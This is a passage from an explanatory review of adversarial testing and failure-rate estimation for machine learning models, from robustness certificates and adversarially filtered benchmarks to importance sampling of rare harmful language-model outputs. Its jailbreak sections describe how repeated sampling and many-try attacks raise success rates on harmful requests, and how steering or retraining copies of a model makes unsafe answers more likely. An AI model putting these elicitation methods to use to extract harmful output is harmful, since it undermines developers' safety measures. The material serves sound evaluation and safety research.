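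The tester has to estimate p and can do so with the rule of three. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.75 ≈ 0.69. The program generates the noise itself, so the trials are independent. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which more copies can reduce. It also applies only to the voting version of the classifier, which is slower and may be less accurate.

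In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used this method to certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images against alterations of length up to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. By 2022 Carlini and colleagues had raised the figure to 71%. An alteration of that length is small for a whole photograph. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image, it changes each value by about a third of one brightness level.

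A certificate for one patient's X-ray doesn't cover the next patient's. If a hospital certified correct answers for 710 of 1,000 random X-rays, the share it could certify across all its patients' X-rays would probably be between 68% and 74%, given the usual margin of error for a held-out score. The certificates also depend on the labels. If the radiologists missed a faint pneumonia and the classifier did too, the program might certify that no small change to the image could alter the wrong answer.

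The proof may also not cover the changes that matter. A different scanner alters an X-ray by far more than a third of a brightness level per pixel, so a fully certified classifier could still misread every image from a portable scanner. Language models are harder to certify, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. To certify that a chatbot never helps with a dangerous request, a developer would first have to define dangerous help precisely enough for a program to check for it in every possible conversation.

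## Are adversarially chosen tests a fair measure of a model?

A tester who has found a model's failures can collect them into a test set and use it to score other models. Some well-known benchmarks began in a similar way. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. The organisers tried each candidate question on leading language models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Models score low on such a benchmark partly because the organisers selected questions that leading models had failed.

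### Choosing a model's own failures

Suppose the developer of the pneumonia classifier builds a new test set from the 50 test images it got wrong. The classifier scores 0% on this set, although it classifies 95% of patients correctly. With enough images, the developer could do the same to a classifier that is 99.9% accurate. The 0% was certain before anyone ran the test, so it can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one.

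Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that adversarially chosen tests can make people fail too. In many language tasks, the official answer is whatever most annotators chose, and careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority for good reasons. An annotator would score 0% on a test set made only of their own disagreements. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially chosen test sets are "meaningless" as measures of capability.

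Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean describing AI systems as less capable than they are. In one case, researchers cited results on ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, although people had written its sentence pairs to fool particular models. Other researchers cite the failures of long-outdated models. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered reading questions in ways that fooled models but not people. The best model they tested scored 81 on the original questions and 39 and 50 on two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77 on the altered sets, but papers kept citing the 2017 results as if they described current systems.

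Bowman worries this damages researchers' credibility. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say it doesn't, and may ignore their warnings about bias too. Bowman asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick that model or a similar one.

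The objection applies only to targeted tests made from a model's failures. The radiographer drew 50 images at random from the portable scanner's records, without looking at the classifier's answers. The score on them estimates the classifier's actual error rate on that scanner's images, and a sound classifier would have passed. Likewise, McCoy and colleagues built HANS from a hypothesis about a shortcut, and a model that didn't use the shortcut could have scored well.

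### Penalising the model used for selection

Suppose a second classifier is also 95% accurate but makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would get about 95% of the first classifier's 50 failures right. If the developer had built the test set from the second classifier's failures, the scores would reverse. Either test set would show a gap of about 95 points between two equally accurate classifiers.

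Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models of the BERT generation. They used AFLite, a method that removes easy examples from an existing dataset. One of the models, the adversary, turns each example into a list of numbers. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the lists from random parts of the training data, then removes every example that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until few examples qualify for removal.

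Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets against each of the 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on what remained. Filtering against a stronger model generally left harder examples. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering against the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%, since there are three possible answers.

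The models' ranking also changed with the choice of adversary. When the researchers filtered the data against a model and then tested a separately trained copy of it, the copy usually fell several places and never rose.

Chance can explain some of the reshuffling. After the strongest filters, nearly all the models scored between 35% and 45% on MNLI, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this, but luck would move a model up about as often as down, so it doesn't explain why models fell when the researchers filtered against them.

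Their evidence on human-written test sets is more limited. ANLI's writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. On the later rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below that. A model with no ability would score about as well as guessing, so a lower score suggests that examples were selected because the model got them wrong. AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions written to fool three models, also seemed hardest for the models its writers had targeted. However, stronger models still tended to do better on both sets, and only two of the targeted models were among the 18 tested.

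Bowman and Dahl note that a new model can top an adversarially filtered benchmark by making fewer errors than the adversary or merely by making different ones. This gives developers an incentive to make their models different from the adversary, for example by avoiding all the data used to train it. The new model's mistakes could then fall on questions the adversary answered correctly, which the filter has removed.

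Phang and colleagues suggest filtering against several varied models at once, which would spread the penalty across them. Bowman and Dahl prefer to keep ordinary benchmarks and add occasional competitions in which testers attack every system and compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. With the two pneumonia classifiers, two equally skilled teams might each spend a day searching for errors, and neither classifier would be penalized for being the one used to choose the images.

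### Doubtful labels and missing skills

A model is counted as failing when its output differs from the label, so a search for failures also picks out mislabeled examples. Suppose 2% of the labels on the 1,000 X-rays are wrong at random, and the classifier's measured error rate is 5%. Of its 50 apparent failures, about 31 are real and 19 are label errors. Wrong labels make up 2% of the original test set but nearly 40% of a test set built from the failures. The problem gets worse as models improve. If the classifier's true error rate were 1%, about two thirds of its 30 or so apparent failures would be label errors.

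Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNLI and a related dataset, where five people had labelled each example. The stronger the adversary, the less those people agreed about the examples that remained. They agreed much more about the examples the filter removed in its first pass. Low agreement can come from a careless label, an ambiguous sentence or a hard question, and the study didn't separate these causes. Bowman and Dahl's example of real ambiguity is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have said yes.

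*Humanity's Last Exam* has had similar trouble. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final review by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid. On the corrected benchmark, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. These gains suggest that the faulty questions made up about a quarter of the benchmark, if scores on the others hardly changed.

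*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that in a separate check of 99 of the benchmark's physics questions, 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. These audits don't prove that selection caused the errors, because very hard questions are also hard to write and check. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers to spot suspicious questions, so they may have been more likely to notice errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them.

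Experts can correct labels after the test examples are selected, as Zhai and colleagues did. For examples where people disagree for good reasons, Phang and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict how opinions divide instead of grading it against the majority answer.

Correcting labels doesn't restore the examples that the filter removed. Bowman and Dahl warn that filtering can remove all examples of some skills that a task requires, because the adversary model already performs them well. If the old pneumonia classifier never misses a large, dense pneumonia, a test built from its failures contains none. A new classifier could then miss every large, dense pneumonia and still get the top score. An ordinary random sample would reveal those misses, so a developer who uses adversarial tests still needs a random sample.

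### Inputs that may never occur

A hospital that wants to know how many patients its classifier will misdiagnose can reasonably leave out X-rays in which each of 50,000 pixels has been shifted in exactly the direction that most misleads the classifier, because no scanner will ever produce such an image.

This objection is much weaker when somebody has a reason to produce the input, as spammers do. Even a medical classifier could attract attackers. If an insurer automatically paid claims whenever the classifier labeled an image "pneumonia", someone might alter images to get paid.

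Others, including Hogg in the case of scientific models, argue that an unrealistic failure still matters because it reveals how the model works. Whether this is right depends partly on what the altered pixels contain, which could be meaningless noise that happens to cause an error or a pattern that really does occur with the label.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, devised an experiment to find out. They describe a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

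E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that is useful but not robust helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label with a change too small for people to see. Ordinary training doesn't exclude such features, because it reinforces anything that predicts the label.

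The researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10 and, for each one, picked a new class at random from the ten. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to the new class, then changed the label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figure was 87.9%.

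In a harder version, every image from one class received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled as horses. A classifier that learned what dogs look like from this set would call real dogs horses, so the visible content could only lower its score. The classifier trained on this set still labeled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that occur in real photographs and help to identify them.

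Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns are useful in general. They made images containing mainly the fragile features and trained models on them by several methods. On a small version of ImageNet, a model trained with labels reached about 65% of the accuracy that training on natural images would have given. Two methods that learn without labels reached only 7% and 14%. Images containing mainly the robust features gave at least 67% with every method. Li and colleagues therefore regard the fragile features as shortcuts.

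The two findings are compatible. The ink on the skin photographs was also a shortcut, and it did predict cancer in the clinics that supplied the data. A successful attack can reveal that a model depends on something people can't see, and a high score on data similar to the training data can't rule out such a dependence. But the attack doesn't show that the dependence will cause errors in ordinary use.

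Some adversarial examples don't use predictive features, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues left open. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with random labels and got 62.0% accuracy. They then separated the two kinds of adversarial example using four copies of the attacked model, each trained from a different random seed. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, the attack has probably used a pattern in the data. If their answers hardly change, it has probably used a quirk of one model's parameters, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

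The mixture depended on how much the attacker could change. When each pixel's brightness could change by at most one level out of 255, about 64% of successful attacks left the copies almost unaffected. The share fell to about 15% at five levels and 0.2% at eight.

Crawford and colleagues also made attacks designed not to work on the copies, then applied small random rotations, crops and colour changes to the altered images. The attacked model then classified about 86% of them correctly, whereas ordinary attacks still fooled it about 95% of the time after the same changes. Errors caused by attacks that don't work on the copies are therefore unlikely to last long in a clinic, where patients move and scanners vary, though an attacker who sends image files directly could still exploit them.

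### How hard the tester tried

The number of failures found depends on the tester's skill and effort as well as on the model. In the CheckList experiment, practitioners with a better method found nearly three times as many bugs in the same model as those without it. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they got the model to misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare rates that don't measure the same thing.

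Their main example is a published comparison of two methods of jailbreaking a language model, which means getting it to comply with requests it should refuse. One method succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%. But the first produced 392 responses to each request, by trying 49 settings eight times each, and a program picked the most promising. The second produced one. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only 1% of the time. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is

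1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

Researchers tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plainly worded requests to Llama 2, an older open model, and sampled 50 responses to each with the randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a jailbreaking method adds little if it can't clearly beat repetition.

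Attacks can succeed equally often against two models on a single try but at very different rates after many tries. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while a second complies with each request 20% of the time. Both have a single-try success rate of 20%. After 49 tries at each request, the share that has worked at least once is still 20% for the first model but almost 100% for the second. Both rates are valid, and which one matters depends on whether the concern is a user who asks once or an attacker who can keep asking.

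The judge can also distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

share of real successes it recognises × α + false alarm rate × (1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system's answers, the judge flags 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second system's answers, it flags 90% of real successes and 30% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Other researchers found this problem in practice, where judges often misclassified a style of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

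Some of the requests used in adversarial tests aren't harmful. One set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set's ten prompts on political activities and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

They accept that red teaming can prove a weakness exists and can turn up problems nobody had thought of, neither of which requires measuring a rate. For comparisons, they ask testers to define what counts as success, which requests they care about and what the attacker can do, and to check the judge separately on each system. Two teams that agree on all this and use the same number of tries can compare their results.

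### Placing models on a common scale

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) try to keep the benefits of choosing test items for each model while making the results comparable. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for prompts that a model passes about half the time rather than ones it always fails.

It relies on the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for human tests. Each AI model has an ability θ, each prompt has a difficulty β, and

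P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model with an ability of 1 passes prompts of difficulty 1 half the time, those of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and those of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. A model that passes 12% of prompts at difficulty 3 therefore gets the same ability estimate as one that passes 50% at difficulty 1, so hard prompts don't lower the estimate as long as their difficulty is known.

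Prompts near 50% are the most informative because the pass rate p responds most to ability there. If ability rises by a small amount d, the pass rate rises by about p(1 − p)d. The standard error of a pass rate measured over N tries is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing the standard error by the response gives the uncertainty about ability:

standard error of θ ≈ 1 / √(N · p(1 − p))

With 40 tries, the standard error of the estimated log-odds of passing is about 0.32 for a prompt the model passes half the time and 1.6 for one it passes 99% of the time. The easier prompt would need about 25 times as many tries to give an equally precise estimate.

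To set up the scale, Wang and colleagues had nine reference models attempt each prompt 40 times. They kept the prompts that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, then estimated the prompts' difficulties and the models' abilities together. They did this separately for four skills: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. This left 183 to 416 prompts per skill.

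A new model attempts prompts from this bank, and after each result the program picks the next prompt that should be most informative. If the model is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, the program makes new prompts by combining simple requests with complications, such as a role-playing story or a length limit, and adjusts them until the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then attempt the new prompts too. Their abilities are already known, so their pass rates determine where the prompts belong on the scale. For example, if a reference model with an ability of 1 passes a new prompt 27% of the time, the prompt's difficulty is about 2.

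The scale was fairly stable. Leaving out any one of the nine models barely changed how the prompts ranked by difficulty and moved that model's estimated ability by at most 0.08. The search also worked as intended for most models, finding harder prompts for stronger models. The rank correlations between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its prompts were 0.90 to 0.97.

The results for new models were mixed. Wang and colleagues tested five models from families that were not among the nine, on all four skills. In seven of the 20 cases, the new model's ability lay outside the range of the reference models, and the researchers completed the extension for six. They estimated ability in two ways, using either the whole bank or only the prompts that the program had picked. For Falcon-H1R-7B, the two estimates for refusing harmful requests moved much closer together, from 3.60 and 4.91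 before the extension to 3.28 and 3.12 after it. For phi-4, the estimates still differed after the extension, at 2.26 and 2.80. The difference is more than ten times the larger of the two reported standard errors, which were calculated as if the prompts' difficulties were known exactly.

Those difficulties are least certain for the hardest prompts, where the extension is most needed. The reference model best at refusing harmful requests had an ability of 1.05. If the Rasch model is right, this reference model would pass a prompt of difficulty 3.3 only about four times in 40, and the weakest would usually fail all 40. The estimated difficulty of Falcon's new prompts therefore depends on a few passes.

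The Rasch model also assumes that prompts have the same order of difficulty for every model. The pneumonia classifier's flaw breaks this assumption, because images from the portable scanner are impossible for that classifier but may be easy for others. Wang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their data. When they left out one reference model, the estimated difficulties typically moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as chance would explain under the Rasch model. A single ability score can therefore hide the isolated weaknesses that targeted probing is good at finding.

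Dynamic Boundary Evaluation thus removes the guaranteed score of 0%. It also reduces the penalty for the model used in the search, because other models set the difficulty of the prompts. Judging can still be faulty, since language models judge the answers for three of the four skills. An ability score also doesn't measure how often a model will fail in use, because that depends partly on how often users send prompts of each difficulty.

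## Can targeted tests estimate how often a model fails?

Targeted tests contain a larger share of hard cases than ordinary use does, but if the tester knows how much larger, a simple correction can estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. The tester can then run most tests where failures are likely. This helps most when failures are so rare that bounding their rate with random tests would take thousands or millions of trials.

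### Weighting the results

Suppose input x turns up in use with probability p(x), and c(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

F = Σ p(x) · c(x)

The tester draws inputs from a different distribution q, the proposal distribution, which favours inputs that may cause trouble. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

F = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · c(x)

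The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, with each failure multiplied by the weight p(x)/q(x). The tester can therefore estimate F from N such draws:

F̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · c(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

If the tester draws an input 500 times as often as it occurs in use, a failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. The estimated failure rate is correct on average as long as every input on which the model can fail has some chance of being drawn.

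Suppose a company tests a driving program in a simulator. Fog makes up 0.1% of trips, and the program crashes on 10% of foggy trips and on no others. The overall crash rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random trips would contain about one foggy trip, and about 90% of such tests would produce no crash.

The tester instead draws 500 foggy trips and 500 others. Fog now makes up half the test instead of 0.1%, so each foggy trip has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Each other trip has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. Around 50 of the foggy trips end in a crash, which gives

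(50 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0001

This is the true rate, 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 13% of the estimate, and random testing would need about 550,000 trips to be as precise.

Now suppose the program also has an unsuspected fault that makes it crash whenever it encounters a certain layout of roadworks. This layout occurs on 0.01% of trips, all of them in clear weather, so the true crash rate is 2 in 10,000. The probability that none of the 500 clear trips includes the layout is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. In that case, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, and the calculated standard error does not reflect the missed crashes.

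In the other 5% of tests, a roadworks crash turns up with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, ten times the true rate. These errors average out if the company repeats the test many times, but a company that tests once will probably believe the program is twice as safe as it is. Because the weights are large, a single false crash report on a clear trip would also raise the estimate by 20 in 10,000.

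### Learning where an agent fails

The tester in this example already knew that fog was dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had a program learn from data which situations were dangerous. They tested two kinds of control agent in simulators. One drove a car round a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body, which started in a random pose, and failed if the body fell.

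The goal was to train a failure predictor, a function f(x) that estimates the probability of failure from a starting situation x. But a typical fully trained humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 attempts, or episodes, and its training had taken about 300,000. Collecting enough of its falls to train a predictor would have taken more episodes than training the agent.

Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on records from the agent's own training. The agent had fallen often early in training, and the training program had already recorded each starting pose and its outcome. They included the stage of training as an input so that the predictor could distinguish the weak early agent from the strong late one.

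To find a failure, the program draws many random starts, runs the agent only from the one that the predictor rates most dangerous, and repeats this until the agent fails. For five driving agents, this took a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and the median reduction was 198-fold. For the humanoid agents, it took 33 episodes instead of 110,000, a 3,100-fold reduction. The reduction in time was smaller because the predictor needs training. Including that training, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

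A simpler search replays the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This also beat random testing for most of the humanoid agents, but one agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell under others.

Estimating the failure rate takes more care. A given start leads to failure only some of the time, since the agent and the simulator both behave partly at random. The variance of the estimate then depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), and the proposal that makes this smallest is

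q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x)

Suppose two starts are equally common, and the agent always fails from one and fails 1% of the time from the other. If the tester samples in proportion to the square root of the failure probability f, the safer start is drawn a tenth as often as the dangerous one, and each failure from it carries 10 times the weight. If the tester samples in proportion to f itself, the safer start is drawn a hundredth as often, and each of its rare failures carries 100 times the weight.

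To sample from this proposal, the program draws a random start and keeps it with probability √f(x). It runs the agent only from the starts it keeps and counts each failure as 1/√f(x). It then multiplies the average over those runs by the mean of √f over many random starts, which takes little computation because it doesn't involve running the agent.

Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against failure rates measured in 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. To come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the driving estimate needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000, and the humanoid estimate needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These reductions are far smaller than those for finding a failure, because a search can stop at the easiest failure to find, while an estimate has to sample every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate.

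The estimates also helped in choosing between agents. In random testing, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent never fell, so there was no basis for choosing among them. Using the weighted estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing.

The method relies on earlier versions of an agent failing in the same kinds of situation as the finished one, only more often. The predictor doesn't need to get the failure rate right, because an error such as rating every start ten times too dangerous cancels out of the estimate. But if training removed all the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictor would direct the tests to the wrong situations, and the estimate would probably be too low, as in the roadworks example.

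Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe some protections. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overrate danger, and the humanoid predictor also gave higher ratings to unfamiliar poses. A tester can run random tests alongside the targeted ones and use the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it wouldn't reveal a new weakness too rare for the random tests to find.

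### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A language model's failures depend on two sources of chance. Users send different prompts, and the model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each word partly at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour.

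Their method forecasts how high the elicitation probability of the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its developer tested. It converts each elicitation probability P to a score ψ = −ln(−ln P). According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, the top scores from many kinds of distribution follow a simple pattern. If one prompt in n has a score of at least ψ, then for large n

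ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrank by a third when n grew tenfold, and a straight line in ψ means it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore reach about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts and never seen a harmful answer would have reason to expect some after release.

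To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models before safety training. In most experiments they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed target sentence, which they could calculate from its word probabilities without sampling any answers. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared them with the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

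Overall, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. But the overall average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

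Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may rely on them when deciding to release a model. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for an alternative method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key terms in them. Their forecasts of whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time were 75% accurate.

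Because the line is based on ten prompts, another sample of 1,000 could produce a noticeably different forecast. The method also can't anticipate a kind of prompt that is missing from the test. If one prompt in 50,000 used a language in which the model had never learned to refuse, a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly include no prompts in that language.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

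Measuring small elicitation probabilities directly takes many answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five openly available models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only the model's favoured answer to each. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

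Importance sampling suits this problem because a language model assigns an exact probability to every answer it can give. The tester can draw answers from a less safe model and weight each harmful one by

w = probability under the original model / probability under the less safe model

Angell and colleagues make the less safe model by steering the original. They average the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, separately over safe and unsafe examples. They then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model writes.

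An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 3% higher than the steered model does, the weight is 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 370, and a few such answers can dominate the estimate. To keep the two models close, the researchers blend the original's probabilities into the steered model's, or switch back to the original after the opening tokens. Either step also ensures that the steered model can still give every answer the original can.

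The method's estimates mostly agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. This comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because the researchers used ordinary samples of 10,000 answers, which would contain only about one failure if the failure rate were 1 in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to fail more often. The training doesn't need examples of the failure, but it needs a substitute score that rises smoothly as the failure gets closer. If the failure is producing a certain word, the score can be the average log-probability of that word at each step. A penalty discourages the copy from moving too far from the original, and the program adjusts the penalty's strength based on how uneven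 the weights are.

Yang and colleagues explain the need for both parts by splitting the variance of the estimate in two. If the copy fails with probability r, then

Var(F̂) = (F² / N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first term shrinks as the copy fails more often. D measures how unevenly the copy has increased the probabilities of the different ways of failing, and it is zero if they have all increased by the same factor.

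Suppose a model has two equally likely ways to fail, and a copy fails half the time, but 99% of its failures are of one kind. D is then about 24, and the estimate needs about 50 times as many answers as it would if the copy produced both kinds equally often. A sample of 100 answers would contain about 50 failures, and there is a 61% chance that all of them would be of the copy's more common kind. The tester would then see many failures with nearly equal weights and report half the true rate. This is why Yang and colleagues warn that testers can't use the weights in a sample to certify that the copy covers failures missing from that sample.

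The researchers tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, two fairly small models. Most of the events were a particular word appearing in up to 50 tokens of text, because the researchers could calculate the true probabilities of such events precisely, down to about 1 in a billion. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method used over 800 times less computation than random sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

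The gains were much smaller for events that required three words. The method reduced computation by a factor of at most 35 when the words had to appear in order and 11 when any order counted. For the most common three-word events, training the copy took far more computation than it saved, and one estimate took about 60 times as much as random sampling. In an example with a probability near 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low. A real failure, such as an agent deleting important files, may have no obvious substitute score. A score that favours only one route to the failure would produce the uneven copy that the penalty is meant to prevent.

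### Steering the search while keeping the original model

Two other methods leave the model unchanged. One, described in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), borrows a technique from the physics of rare molecular events. A program cuts a finished text at some point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the new text by a rule that favours high values of a chosen score, then repeats the process. The researchers combine runs that favour the score to different degrees, and weight the texts to reflect how often the original model would produce them. In one experiment, they used the method to study how often a model that writes simple children's stories produces text that is very hard to read.

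A search that changes a text a little at a time can get stuck far from the failures. Yang and colleagues applied the method to their word events, and it worked for moderately rare ones but found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, shift computation between unfinished answers. Suppose a program starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after a few words. Two of the beginnings look like they might lead to a harmful answer, so the program makes 50 copies of those two and keeps 50 of the other 98. The two beginnings had a total weight of 0.02, so each of their copies gets 0.0004, while each of the others gets 0.0196. The program can repeat this reallocation at later pauses. If the model instead finishes all 100 answers after the first reallocation,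 and the only harmful ones are five of the copies with weight 0.0004, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

The estimate is correct on average however the program groups the beginnings, but bad groups mean it needs more answers. Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic endings to a children's story, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Grouping first by the model's activations and later by a toxicity score needed about half as many answers as random sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many, since the first few words of a story rarely reveal how it will end. Grouping at random needed more than five times as many.

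Even with the best grouping, separate estimates, each based on 14,336 answers, had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself. The reference value came from about 13 toxic endings in a million stories, so its standard error is about 28%. The small differences in accuracy that the researchers report between their best versions therefore mean little.

They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, where their method came closer to the reference values than two methods that sample from an altered distribution, including Angell and colleagues' method. But in two of the three categories they highlight, the model failed often enough (on 2.6% and 3.8% of answers) that estimates from random sampling with the same number of answers, 1,024, would have varied about as little as the new method's.

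The method's clearer advantage is that testers can reuse its samples when they broaden the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, their method's reused samples gave estimates within about 14% of the reference. The two methods that had aimed their samples at the original, narrower definition underestimated the failure rate under the broadest definition by about 60%, because they had rarely generated the newly included stories.

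### Moving the search inside the model

The remaining approach treats the prompts as random and the model's response to each prompt as fixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) draw inputs from a stated distribution and estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. Whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, a test of a million random inputs will almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

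Importance sampling over input texts has often failed in this setting too, because the search never found a text that triggered the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, search over activations instead, because these numbers can be changed gradually, while text can only be changed by swapping whole tokens. They fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce just before the model chooses a token, then draw many points from it. They keep the points closest to making the model choose the target token, copy them, shift the copies randomly, and repeat with a stricter cut-off.

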